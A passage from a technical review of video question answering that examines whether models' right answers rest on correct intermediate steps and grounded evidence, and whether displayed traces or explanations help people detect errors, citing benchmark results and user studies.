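A learned question parser, similar to STAIR's program generator, translates the question into a program. The executor chooses a rule for each part based on the type of question and the types of its sub-questions. Simple parts, such as checking whether a television is present, run directly on the labels, while other parts use the results of earlier steps. For the cooking question, a rule called `objects_after` would select what the person watches after the cooking and return "television".

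The executor stores each result in a trace, with the labels that support it. Later rules read their inputs from this trace, so a person can inspect the same results that the system uses. If the scene parser labels the television as a window, the rule returns "window", and no hidden vector can restore the correct object. The scene parser is also trained on scene labels, not final answers, so training does not reward it for encoding a guess about the answer in its labels.

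This removes the main uncertainty about STAIR, but it also removes a module network's ability to compensate for a bad step. When the find module missed one of two dogs, the final answer was still right because a later module made up for the error. In NS-VideoQA, a wrong label goes directly into every rule that uses it.

NS-DR, an earlier system with a symbolic executor, answered questions about CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated videos of colliding objects. Liang and colleagues say that such systems were unsuitable for real-world videos, where scenes are much more complex.

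### What perfect labels change

Liang and colleagues also ran the executor on correct labels instead of the scene parser's labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for some question types. The last column shows how often people agreed with the benchmark's answers.

| Question type | Own labels | Perfect labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether a relation exists | 72.94 | 99.00 | 92.00 |
| longest or shortest action | 53.68 | 100 | 76.00 |
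| choice between two options | 31.86 | 84.67 | 88.00 |
| interaction at a given time | 50.76 | 73.80 | 96.00 |
| whether two things are equal | 53.52 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
| "and" or "xor" (exactly one of two) | 51.07 | 53.89 | 76.00 |
| first or last object or action | 13.19 | 46.01 | 88.00 |
| overall | 23.51 | 74.52 | 84.36 |

Perfect labels raised the overall score by 51 points, two-thirds of the distance from 23.51% to 100%. Most of the errors therefore came from perception, where the system misidentified objects, relations or actions, or got their times wrong. For example, the rule for comparing durations made no mistakes in finding the longest action when the times were correct.

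The overall scores need some caution because they don't match the definition Liang and colleagues give, which is the average across question types. The published scores by type average about 53% with the system's own labels and 81% with perfect ones. Even by those averages, perfect labels remove about 60% of the shortfall from 100%. Neither set of figures is comparable with STAIR's accuracy on AGQA, because the questions and the scoring differ. On the same benchmark, the best of three conventional networks scored 14.98% overall.

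Some of the simpler scores are also inflated, because the correct answer to every test question about whether a relation exists was "yes". A system that always answered "yes" would score 100% on these questions. They can show that a system missed a relation, but not that it detected one that wasn't there.

The remaining shortfall with perfect labels is 25.48 points. Mistakes in the scene graphs probably don't explain it, because AGQA's answers come from the same graphs. If a pillow is labeled "blanket" in a graph, AGQA's answer is "blanket" too. Programs and rules that matched AGQA's should therefore reproduce nearly all the answers, as Wang and colleagues' code did for about 95% of their training examples.

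Liang and colleagues say that ambiguous rules can lead to errors even when the labels are accurate. Time words are a likely source of these errors, because a rule that departs from AGQA's frame-based definition of "before" would give some wrong answers. Such a mismatch could explain some of the errors on questions about interactions at a given time, though Liang and colleagues do not break the errors down by cause.

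Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the errors on "and" and "xor" questions, because their rules are simple. With its own labels, the system was right on 96.28% of these questions when the answer was "yes" but on only 5.85% when it was "no", so it answered "yes" almost every time. Perfect labels barely improved the average accuracy. The cause may be a mistake in the programs or in the code that runs them.

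The perfect-label experiment tested the question parser together with the rules, and the parser makes mistakes. In one published example, it swapped the order of two sub-questions, so the rule that compares two objects received the wrong inputs and gave the opposite answer. In another, it predicted the wrong function for one side of a comparison. Both mistakes are visible in the program, but the overall score of 74.52% doesn't separate parser errors from rule errors. Running the rules on correct programs as well as correct labels would separate them.

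## How often is a right answer reached through wrong steps?

AGQA-Decomp, the benchmark on which Liang and colleagues tested NS-VideoQA, can also test networks that don't show their steps. *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (Gandhi, Gul and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark, which asks about each step in a separate question. If a network correctly answers that a phone was the first thing a person touched, a tester can also ask whether the person touched anything and whether there is a phone in the video. Wrong answers to these questions would suggest that the network did not reach the right answer through these steps.

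### From one question to a graph of sub-questions

AGQA-Decomp starts from the 2.3 million balanced questions of AGQA 2.0. For "What is the first object that the person is touching?", the program is

`first(objects(objExists(person), relationExists(touching)))`

Gandhi and colleagues wrote software that works down to the innermost functions and turns each into a question. In this example, the questions are "Does a person exist?" and "Is the person touching something?" The two functions also pass the phrases "person" and "touching" to `objects`, which combines them into "What is the person touching?" Adding `first` gives the original question. The resulting graph links each question to the simpler ones it is built from.

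| Question | Immediate sub-questions |
|---|---|
| What is the first object that the person is touching? | What is the person touching? |
| What is the person touching? | Does a person exist? Is the person touching something? |

This graph has three sub-questions, but the average is 11.49. The benchmark has 4.55 million sub-questions in total, on about 9,600 videos.

Some of the sub-questions already had answers in AGQA, and others could be deduced. For example, if a person is touching a dish, then there is a person, there is a dish, and the person is touching something. A "no" implies less, because the dish may be present even if nobody is touching it. To get more "no" answers, Gandhi and colleagues paid people to mark which objects were absent from 88 of the videos.

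Three people also judged each question in a sample, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's answer 84.36% of the time. The evaluation leaves out two open-ended types of question because agreement on them was below 70%. "What is the person touching?" belongs to one of these types, so the measures that rely on sub-questions cannot be calculated for questions about the first object, including this example.

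### Four measures

Each measure compares a question, here called the parent, with the sub-questions immediately below it.

Compositional accuracy (CA) is the accuracy on parents for which the network answered every immediate sub-question correctly:

CA = right parents with all sub-answers right / all parents with all sub-answers right

"Right for the wrong reasons" (RWR) is the accuracy on the remaining parents:

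RWR = right parents with a wrong sub-answer / all parents with a wrong sub-answer

Delta is RWR minus CA. It is negative if a network is more accurate when its sub-answers are right, as expected of a network that reasons in steps.

Internal consistency (IC) is the percentage of logical checks that a network's answers pass, averaged over the different rules. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For example, if a network answers "doorway" to "Is the doorway or the cup the first object they went behind?", it should answer "yes" when asked whether the doorway was the first object and "no" when asked whether the cup was.

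Despite its name, "right for the wrong reasons" (RWR) is not the share of right answers that had wrong steps. The invented counts below show how the two measures differ for two networks, each tested on 1,000 parents.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| parents with all sub-answers right | 800 | 200 |
| right parents among these | 600 | 150 |
| parents with a wrong sub-answer | 200 | 800 |
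| right parents among these | 92 | 368 |
| CA | 75% | 75% |
| RWR | 46% | 46% |
| share of right parents that had a wrong sub-answer | 92 of 692, or 13% | 368 of 518, or 71% |

The two networks have identical scores, but 13% of one network's right answers come with at least one wrong sub-answer, compared with 71% of the other's. This share can't be calculated from Gandhi and colleagues' results tables because they don't show how often all the sub-answers were right.

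An RWR near 50% is also easy to misread, because a network that guesses on yes/no questions will have an RWR of about 50%, whatever it answered to the sub-questions. Even a network that reasons well can have an RWR above zero. If it mistakes a phone for a tissue, for example, it can still correctly answer "no" to a question about a dish.

### Three networks and a baseline that never sees the video

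Gandhi and colleagues trained HCRN and two other conventional networks, HME and PSAC, on AGQA's questions and the new sub-questions, then tested them. They also scored a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each question type.

| System | CA | RWR | Delta | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCRN | 74.59 | 46.22 | −28.37 | 47.62 |
| HME | 49.28 | 25.29 | −23.99 | 54.31 |
| PSAC | 60.97 | 36.68 | −24.28 | 48.30 |
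| most common answer | 80.06 | 37.97 | −42.09 | undefined |

HCRN was 28 points more accurate when its sub-answers were right. This gap is weak evidence that HCRN reasons in steps, because the baseline, which doesn't use the video, had a larger gap and the highest CA of all.

A network can produce this pattern by giving the same answer to every question about a video. If it answers "yes" to every question about half of the videos and "no" to every question about the rest, and all the correct answers are "yes", its CA is 100% and its RWR is 0%, though it has not combined any intermediate results.

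The most common type of test question in AGQA-Decomp asks whether something exists or happens before, after, during or between other events. The baseline always answers "yes" to these questions and scored 98.79% on CA and 97.58% on RWR, so "yes" must be the correct answer to nearly all the parent questions of this type that count toward the two measures. HME almost always answered "no" to these questions, and its RWR on them was 1.96%. Its low overall RWR probably reflects answering "no" here more than sound reasoning.

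Results for single question types are easier to interpret. "Choose" questions offer two options, and "equals" questions ask whether two things are the same.

| Question type and measure | HCRN | HME | PSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose, CA | 51.19 | 55.24 | 46.49 |
| choose, RWR | 47.05 | 48.28 | 48.09 |
| choose, IC | 5.75 | 0.65 | 12.18 |
| equals, CA | 47.71 | 52.88 | 49.00 |
| equals, RWR | 51.67 | 47.15 | 50.36 |
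| equals, IC | 28.10 | 43.35 | 39.26 |

All the accuracies are close to 50%, so answering sub-questions correctly barely helped. On "equals" questions, HCRN and PSAC did slightly better when they got a sub-question wrong.

Self-consistency on "choose" questions was at most 12.18%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A network that answers "doorway" must then answer "yes" to a question about the doorway and "no" to one about the cup. HME failed because it answered "no" to nearly every question of this kind. HCRN answered "yes" more often but passed only 5.75% of the checks, perhaps because it tended to give the same answer to two questions that differ by one word.

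The best evidence of competence is HCRN's performance on questions that join two facts with "and". When its sub-answers were right, HCRN correctly answered 90.66% of these questions when the answer was "yes" and 84.52% when it was "no". It also passed 74.04% of the consistency checks. HME had a higher compositional accuracy (CA) for "and", 95.81%, but got only 41.95% right when the answer was "yes".

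### Right sub-answers may not be enough

CA is based on the assumption that correct sub-answers are enough to answer the parent question. This is true for questions joined by "and", but not for questions about order. For example, "Is the person touching a doorway before smiling at something?" has the sub-questions "Is the person touching a doorway?" and "Is a person smiling at something?" Two "yes" answers don't show which action came first. A network that gets the parent question wrong may have failed to find when the actions happened, rather than failed to combine its sub-answers. STAIR's programs have a separate step for each time span, so they would show this kind of error.

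Wrong labels also affect the scores. A question such as "Is a person holding a doorway?" has three sub-questions, which ask whether a person, a doorway and the act of holding appear in the video. People agreed with 92% of the benchmark's labels for such sub-questions. If the errors are independent, all three labels are correct only 78% of the time. A network that always agreed with people would then seem to get a sub-question wrong on about a fifth of questions like this one.

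Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether users could judge which answers to trust by a network's self-consistency. For each graph, they compared the percentage of consistency checks that a network passed with its accuracy on all the questions in the graph. The correlation was negative for all three networks, so each tended to be less accurate on the graphs where it was more consistent: −0.206 for HCRN, −0.424 for PSAC and −0.532 for HME. The researchers point out that HME usually answers "no", which keeps it consistent but often makes it wrong, because "no" is the rarer answer in these graphs.

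### NS-VideoQA's scores

Liang and colleagues report the same four measures for NS-VideoQA, with a CA of 51.44%, an RWR of 23.00%, a Delta of −28.44 and an IC of 37.04%. It has the best CA, Delta and IC of the four systems in their table but ranks third on RWR, where lower is better. However, their figures for the three older networks differ greatly from the original ones.

| System | CA, Gandhi | CA, Liang | RWR, Gandhi | RWR, Liang | IC, Gandhi | IC, Liang |
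|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCRN | 74.59 | 37.52 | 46.22 | 29.07 | 47.62 | 26.62 |
| HME | 49.28 | 23.10 | 25.29 | 18.77 | 54.31 | 35.67 |
| PSAC | 60.97 | 45.23 | 36.68 | 19.14 | 48.30 | 24.85 |

Averaging explains part of the difference. Gandhi and colleagues define overall CA and RWR by pooling all parents. Liang and colleagues' overall figures for the older networks match an average over 14 question types that counts types with no value as zero. HME has no CA for eight of the 14 types, so the zeros lower its average from 53.9% to 23.1%. Without the zeros, NS-VideoQA would still have the highest CA, at about 67%, but the systems' averages would cover different question types.

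The test questions also differ. Liang and colleagues include the open-ended types that Gandhi and colleagues left out, and their questions about whether an object or relation exists never have "no" as the correct answer.

Their formula for IC also departs from the original. As written, it counts the related sub-questions a system answers correctly, not the answers that agree with each other. This may explain why NS-VideoQA scored only 37.04%. A system that applies fixed rules to one list of labels should rarely contradict itself, unless it translates a sub-question differently when that question is asked separately.

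The ranking reverses when Liang and colleagues group the same results by the rule that joins the sub-questions. NS-VideoQA then has the lowest CA, 36.40%, compared with 62.25% for HCRN, 62.63% for PSAC and 86.52% for HME. Its weakest rules include those for time. When all its sub-answers were right, it correctly answered only 23.80% of "after" questions, 21.69% of "before" questions and 7.80% of "while" questions. On "equals" questions, its accuracy was 91.67% with right sub-answers and 49.52% otherwise, as expected of a system that uses its steps. These scores support Liang and colleagues' case for some operations but don't establish that NS-VideoQA combines steps better overall.

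### Separate questions and a single computation

When a tester asks HCRN a sub-question, the network runs again from the start with different words. The test can show whether the network's answers are consistent, but not how it reached the original answer. A network might answer "Did they cook some food?" and "What did they watch?" correctly, yet answer "After cooking some food what did they watch?" by guessing from the word "watch". It might also detect a doorway while answering a long question, but fail on "Does a doorway exist?" because the wording is unusual.

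A module network allows a more direct count, because the same run produces its intermediate results and its answer. For STAIR, published averages give a rough lower limit. With intermediate supervision, Filter's top name was wrong about 75% of the time, and STAIR answered about 55% of AGQA's questions correctly. If every question had exactly one Filter step, at least 30% of all questions (75 + 55 − 100) would combine a wrong name with a right answer, which is more than half of the right answers. Real programs have anywhere from no Filter steps to several, so the true share could be higher or lower. Filter's vector may also contain the right information even when its top name is wrong.

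### Do right answers point to the right moment?

Another way to test a model without visible steps is to ask where in the video its evidence is. Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, built NExT-GQA for this purpose. They took multiple-choice questions about cause and time order from the NExT-QA dataset and had people mark the part of the video that supports each answer. The marked segments average about 7 seconds, in videos of about 40 seconds.

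Xiao and colleagues usually derived a time span from the models' attention, because the models they tested were not designed to output one. They started with the frame that had the most attention and added neighboring frames whose attention was above a threshold. A span passed if at least half of it lay inside the marked segment. This rule is lenient because a short clip can be enough to support an answer, so a two-second span inside a seven-second segment passes.

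| | Right answers (%) | Right answers with a passing span (%) |
|---|---|---|
| random guessing | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| Temp[CLIP] | 59.4 | 15.2 |
| FrozenBiLM | 69.1 | 15.8 |
| people | 93.3 | 82.1 |

FrozenBiLM, which adds video to a pre-trained language model, was the most accurate of the models whose attention Xiao and colleagues analyzed. It answered 69.1% of questions correctly, but only 15.8% of questions both correctly and with grounding in the video, so about 23% of its right answers were grounded. For people, the figure is 88%. The paper's introduction says that only 16% of FrozenBiLM's right answers were grounded, but that figure is a share of all questions.

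FrozenBiLM's spans passed about as often when its answer was right (23%) as they did across all questions (22.1%). The location of its attention was therefore almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct.

Removing the evidence shows more directly whether a model needs it. When Xiao and colleagues gave FrozenBiLM only frames from outside the marked segment, its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.2%. A version trained without any video reached 56.7%, so the video was useful, but the marked segment hardly mattered. Some of the remaining frames may have contained the same evidence, since the scenes change little. Even so, the marked segment was usually not the reason for FrozenBiLM's answers.

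### How models of 2025 and 2026 score

*What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) still uses NExT-GQA, and its main score is the percentage of right answers with a passing span. Newer benchmarks have longer videos and require models to state their evidence, so researchers don't have to derive it from attention.

*VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has 500 difficult questions about videos that average 11 minutes. A model has to give a short answer, such as a number or a word. In response to separate prompts, it then has to give the times of the evidence and boxes around the relevant objects. A time span passes if the time it shares with the correct span, divided by the total time the two cover, is above 0.3. Boxes have to pass a similar test.

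| | Right answer (%) | And right time (%) | And right boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| people, on 50 of the questions | 67.6 | 63.5 | 55.8 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate of the 19 models, gave a passing time for 57% of its right answers. That figure slightly understates its ability because 58 questions have no marked times and count as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 34%, but it received at most 96 frames per video, while the Gemini models received full videos with sound.

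Meng and colleagues also told models in words when and where the evidence appeared. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy rose from 24.8% to 33.0% when it was given the correct times, and to 40.0% when it was also given the object positions. Finding the evidence was therefore part of the difficulty, but the model still got most questions wrong even with both.

*EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,027 multiple-choice questions on videos of 1 to 12 minutes. The questions require both sound and pictures, and a model returns its answer and its evidence together. The table divides the results for seven models by whether the answer was right and whether the evidence was well located, meaning an overlap of at least 0.5 for both sound and pictures. The last column is calculated from the others.

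| Model | Right, well located | Right, poorly located | Wrong, well located | Wrong, poorly located | Right answers with poorly located evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.8 | 38.2 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.4 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 21.5 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.0 | 41.0 | 6.8 | 25.2 | 60% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 21.5 | 35.3 | 8.3 | 34.7 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.2 | 31.3 | 8.8 | 41.5 | 63% |
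| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 13.1 | 36.6 | 5.5 | 44.7 | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 11.8 | 46.5 | 4.4 | 37.3 | 80% |

Between 48% and 80% of right answers came with poorly located evidence. CA and RWR don't provide the equivalent figure for sub-answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest accuracy of the 24 models tested, at 79.4%. The newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 61.4%, and human experts scored 96.8%.

Evidence can count as "poorly located" even when the model pointed to the right event. If the evidence lasts from second 10 to second 14 and a model gives seconds 8 to 18, the span includes all the evidence but has an overlap of only 0.4. A more lenient score in *EvaOmni* counts a marked segment as found if the model's span touches it at all. By this standard, Gemini 3.7 Flash found about 89% of the marked evidence on the questions it answered correctly, so many of its location failures must come from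 imprecise boundaries.

Correct answers are backed by less of the evidence on the hardest questions, which require several steps or evidence from distant parts of the video. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 79.1% of these correctly, about the same share as overall, but found only about 62% of the marked evidence when it was right. Hu, Yao and colleagues suggest that part of the evidence may be enough to rule out the wrong options.

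Neither benchmark shows that the stated evidence produced the answer. *VideoZeroBench* uses separate prompts for the answer and the evidence. *EvaOmni* requires both in one reply, with the answer first. A language model writes its reply in order, so the times it writes after the answer cannot have influenced that answer, although the model may have located the evidence internally or in earlier reasoning.

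Unlike FrozenBiLM's attention, the times that these newer models output give some indication of whether an answer is right. Gemini 3.7 Flash located the evidence well for 52% of its right answers and 29% of its wrong ones. The other six models were also roughly twice as likely to locate it well when they were right than when they were wrong. Poorly located evidence is therefore only a weak reason to doubt an answer, since even the best model located it poorly for nearly half of its right answers.

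## Can people use intermediate results to catch mistakes?

Wang and colleagues publish two example traces from STAIR, each showing the intermediate results behind a single answer. The first question asks whether the last thing a person touched was a table. An auditor can see how Filter's output, "phone", leads to the answer "no", and can play the end of the video to confirm that the person touches a phone. But Filter missed a tissue, which an auditor can discover only by watching the video. If the question had been about a tissue, the same omission would probably have led to a wrong "no", and the trace would have looked just as convincing.

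The second trace ends in a wrong answer after Filter fails to recognize a pillow. An auditor who compares the results with the video can rule out Localize and ExistsFrame and place the fault in Filter. The trace doesn't show why Filter failed, and the auditor would have to replace Filter's output with the right name to find out whether that corrects the answer.

Wang and colleagues knew the correct answers when they read these traces, and they report no user study. Other researchers have tested people on similar displays, but their studies measure different things. Understanding a trace means following what each step did. Predicting whether the answer is right is harder, because a step can be clear and still be wrong. Locating the faulty step, as in the pillow example, is a third task. A display that helps people with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

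### The Stack-NMN study

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* that earlier papers had called module networks interpretable without testing this on people. Their own network, Stack-NMN, answers questions about CLEVR's rendered images, and its modules pass each other attention maps rather than names. At each step it runs every module and averages the outputs, using weights that depend on the question, so it can learn by ordinary back-propagation even without expert layouts (correct programs supplied for the training questions).

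After training, a single module typically gets more than 98% of the weight at each step. The display shows that module, its attention map and the question words it uses most. When Hu and colleagues kept only the top module at each step, accuracy fell by less than four points, so the display leaves out little that affects the answer.

A study compared Stack-NMN with MAC, which also produces attention maps at every step but has no named modules. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, received $0.50 per example. In the first test, the workers saw the steps and the answer for 200 examples from each model and rated how clearly they understood the reasoning, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second, they saw the steps without the answer and predicted whether the model had succeeded. Half of the 200 examples were successes, so guessing would score 50%.

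| Model | Clarity | Correct predictions (%), with 95% interval | Model's accuracy on CLEVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
| Stack-NMN, without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

Workers found Stack-NMN's modular steps much clearer than MAC's steps. Some of that difference may come from length, since MAC always used 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN used on average.

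The evidence on prediction is weaker. Only the version without expert layouts beat guessing by more than the margin of error, and its six-point lead over MAC could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues don't report the number of workers, but the margins of error match 200 judgments per model. With so few judgments, a difference of less than about ten points is not statistically significant.

The version with the clearest steps also had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that expert layouts teach the network to produce an intuitive program that doesn't match how it solves the problem. Their explanation is plausible, though the eight-point gap between the two versions could also be due to chance.

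Even 62.5% accuracy would be of limited use in practice, where most answers are right. Suppose the network answers 930 of 1,000 questions correctly, and people judge right and wrong answers equally well. They would flag about 44 of the 70 mistakes, but also about 349 right answers, so only about one in nine flagged answers would be wrong.

### Why attention maps reveal so few wrong answers

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested how well 280 Mechanical Turk workers could predict the behavior of a conventional network that answers questions about images. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The explanations tested were attention maps, Grad-CAM maps of influential image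 regions, and bars showing the network's confidence in its top five answers. None of them made a significant difference to how well workers predicted the network's behavior.

Practice did help workers who were told the network's actual results on the first 50 images. They became 13 percentage points better at predicting failures on the next 50, and their accuracy at predicting exact answers rose from 21% to 51%. They had learned the network's habits, such as its tendency to answer "no" when asked about rain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also mention that when they tried the tasks themselves, they easily saw patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

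Maps can also have little effect on people. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomized trial in which people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help. Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate. Adding a map of the regions behind the guess did not significantly change their accuracy or trust, and neither did adding a random map.

One explanation, from *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), is that people tend to expect a right answer when a map highlights the relevant part of the image. But the maps matched the places where people look almost equally well for right answers (a correlation of 0.32) and wrong ones (0.31). For example, a map can highlight a truck even when the network names the wrong kind of truck.

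Ray and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and made "error maps" of the regions that led to those predictions. Five workers judged each example, giving 2,250 to 3,960 judgments per group. The table shows how often the workers correctly predicted whether the answer would be right.

| What people saw | All answers (%) | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
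|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 57.2 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| ordinary attention map | 56.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| most informative attention map, with error map | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| attention map trained to match human attention, with error map | 60.1 | 65.2 | 55.1 |

The first kind of error display helped people catch 11 percentage points more of the failures, but they also doubted more of the correct answers. Ray and colleagues describe the overall gain as 30%, although accuracy rose only from 57% to 60%. The second network predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, so a plain warning from it might have helped people more than its maps did.

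*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) tested more kinds of explanation and had a more encouraging result. Its 90 participants, in six groups of 15, made 10,513 predictions. Five groups saw explanations, which included attention maps, outlined objects, and labeled boxes with short descriptions. Explanations significantly improved predictions when the system was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help, but not when it was right.

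However, in cases where the system was wrong, people predicted less accurately when they rated the explanations as more helpful. Users' ratings of a display are therefore a poor test of whether it helps them find mistakes. The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others, and interviews suggested that some participants were overwhelmed by the amount of information or confused when explanations conflicted.

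The labels and descriptions in this study came from human annotations of the image, which the system combined with its attention map. Unlike Filter's readout, they would therefore name an object correctly even if the network had misidentified it.

One group could also edit the attention map and see how the answer changed. These participants became more confident, but they made less accurate predictions from the original map than the other explanation groups did. One edit per question may not have been enough to teach them how the system worked.

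### Names and times in a video study

The study closest to STAIR is *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020). Its system answers yes/no questions about cooking videos, such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" It marks the relevant parts of the video and lists the actions, objects and locations it has detected there, with a score for each. Most of the videos last about two minutes.

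Nourani and colleagues recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers, in four groups of 40. Everyone answered 20 questions and could play the videos freely. One group worked without the system, the second saw only its answers, the third saw its answers and real explanations, and the fourth saw its answers with explanations that belonged to other questions. The last three groups all saw the same 20 answers, 16 of which were correct.

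People who saw the real explanations made fewer errors and finished faster than people who saw only the answers or worked alone. Without explanations, the system's answers gave no significant benefit.

People who saw explanations taken from other questions made more errors than people who saw only the answers. They were also quicker and agreed with the system less often, so they seem to have rejected right answers because the explanations made no sense. This is the opposite of blind trust, but it is still harmful when the system is usually right.

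STAIR could have the same problem. Filter's top name is usually wrong, and someone who sees "window" in the trace but a television in the video has a reason to reject the answer, even when it is correct. The cooking system's labels were much more accurate, with a Jaccard index of 0.87, meaning that the labels shared by the predicted and correct sets made up 87% of all the labels in either. But Nourani and colleagues measured this on frames from the same 17 videos they used for training, so accuracy on new videos could be lower.

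The participants who saw the system's answers then predicted its answers to 20 new questions without explanations. Those who had seen real explanations did no better than the others. The explanations had helped people judge individual answers but had not helped them learn when the system tends to fail. All the groups had received the correct answer after each of the first 20 questions, which may have taught them most of what they could learn about how the system behaves.

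*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes later work by Nourani's team in which people made significantly more errors if they saw a system's strengths first. Showing people STAIR's successful trace first could therefore make them less careful with the next trace.

### Can people tell what went wrong?

People can know that an answer is wrong without knowing what caused the mistake. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested this by giving image systems a known defect. The systems received some images in grayscale, while participants always saw the color versions. The systems got every grayscale example wrong after getting it right in color, so the missing color caused the mistakes.

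Half of the 160 participants saw only the systems' answers, while the other half also saw written explanations. Each person judged 32 examples, rating how well the system recognized colors, shapes, materials and the general scene. Some systems had not received color information. If the explanations had helped people notice this, they would have rated those systems lower on color in particular. Instead, explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, whether or not they had received color information.

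The explanations were misleading because they mentioned colors that the systems could not detect. Given a grayscale image, one system explained a wrong answer by referring to a "large yellow shiny cylinder". The systems had learned to write such sentences from examples of explanations, and nothing forced those sentences to describe the systems' actual computations. A module's readout at least comes from a value that the next module receives, but people may still be unable to use it to find a fault.

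As of December 2026, no user study appears to have tested whether people can find the faulty step in a module network's program. AGQA's scene graphs would make such a study possible. But several of STAIR's steps may be wrong at once, and the first error a person notices may not have affected the answer. So researchers would first need to correct each step in turn and see which correction fixes the answer. They could then ask one group to find that step using names and times, and another group to find it using only attention maps.

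### The work of checking

Checking a step can require watching the video. AGQA's videos are so short that a person could often watch one and answer the question faster than they could inspect every step of a program. Intermediate results could save more time on long videos, where Localize might narrow an hour of footage to a few seconds.

How much time intermediate results save depends on the type of mistake. If Localize marks ten seconds as cooking, a person can check this by watching those ten seconds. But they have to watch the rest of the video to find another period of cooking that Localize missed. The missing tissue in STAIR's first trace is also an omission, and a person can't tell from the name "phone" that anything is missing.

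*PageGuide* (2026) gives some idea of the possible benefit, though it studied web pages rather than video. It describes a browser extension that points to the evidence for an AI system's answer. With the extension, people correctly judged 86% of right answers, up from 71%, and 70% of wrong answers, up from 60%. Their average checking time fell from 82 to 71 seconds for right answers but stayed at about 76 seconds for wrong ones.

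Some checks don't require the video. If the question is "Did they watch a television after cooking some food?", Filter returns "window", and the answer is "yes", a reader can see the contradiction in the trace. In a study of text questions, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong ones. With STAIR, however, many right answers would show contradictions too.

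People may also check less than they intend to. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a small study of questions about documents, apparently with 17 participants, in which people said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. The study did not measure whether they would actually keep checking after hundreds of answers.

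Another option is to show how reliable each explanation is. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gave explanations of answers about images one score for matching the image and another for giving details that favored the chosen answer over the alternatives. On the A-OKVQA dataset, showing people the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance on wrong answers by 15.4%. STAIR could show how often Filter's names have been correct at each level of a program, so people would know which steps most need checking against the video.

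## Are the steps easier to check when a program calls large pre-trained models?

When STAIR's Filter module finds a television, a person reads the name "television", but the next module receives a vector. In visual programming, a person can display and read the same value that the next line of code receives. A language model translates the question into ordinary code that calls pre-trained vision models, and the code's variables hold boxes, counts, words or pictures.

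Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, built an early system of this kind, VisProg, for still images. It needs no training of its own. GPT-3, an older language model, receives a few hand-written pairs of questions and programs, followed by the new question, and continues the pattern without seeing the image. For "What color is the curtain that is to the right of the mirror?", the program in simplified notation is:

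```
box = Loc(image, "mirror")
right_side = CropRight(image, box)
answer = Vqa(right_side, "What color is the curtain?")
```

Loc is an object detector that draws a box around the mirror. CropRight is ordinary code that keeps only the part of the image to the right of the box. Vqa calls ViLT, a model that answers questions about images, with a smaller image and an easier question than the originals.

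Each of VisProg's 20 modules also produces a small display of its input and output, and the system joins these displays into one page. For the curtain question, a reader would see the box around the mirror, the cropped picture and the answer. If Loc had drawn its box around a window, the mistake would be obvious.

VisProg's best version, which took a vote over five runs, correctly answered 50.5% of a sample of GQA questions. ViLT correctly answered 47.8% of them when it received the whole question.

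### Revising an instruction after reading the steps

Gupta and Kembhavi also tested whether the display helps users get better results. They used 100 instructions for labeling people or objects in images and 107 for editing images. When an instruction failed, the display gave clues about how to reword it. For example, the detector worked better with "kitchen appliance" than with "item", and the language model that supplied names needed "most recent CEO of IBM" rather than "CEO of IBM".

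Rewording the instructions raised the F1 score for labeling from 63.7 to 75.7 and the share of correct edits from 59.8% to 66.4%. But Gupta and Kembhavi don't report who reworded them and had no comparison group that did so without seeing the steps. A second attempt at a failed instruction might have raised the scores even without the steps. The experiment also started from known failures, so it shows that the steps can help people fix an instruction but doesn't test whether they help people notice a wrong answer.

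### A program for video, step by step

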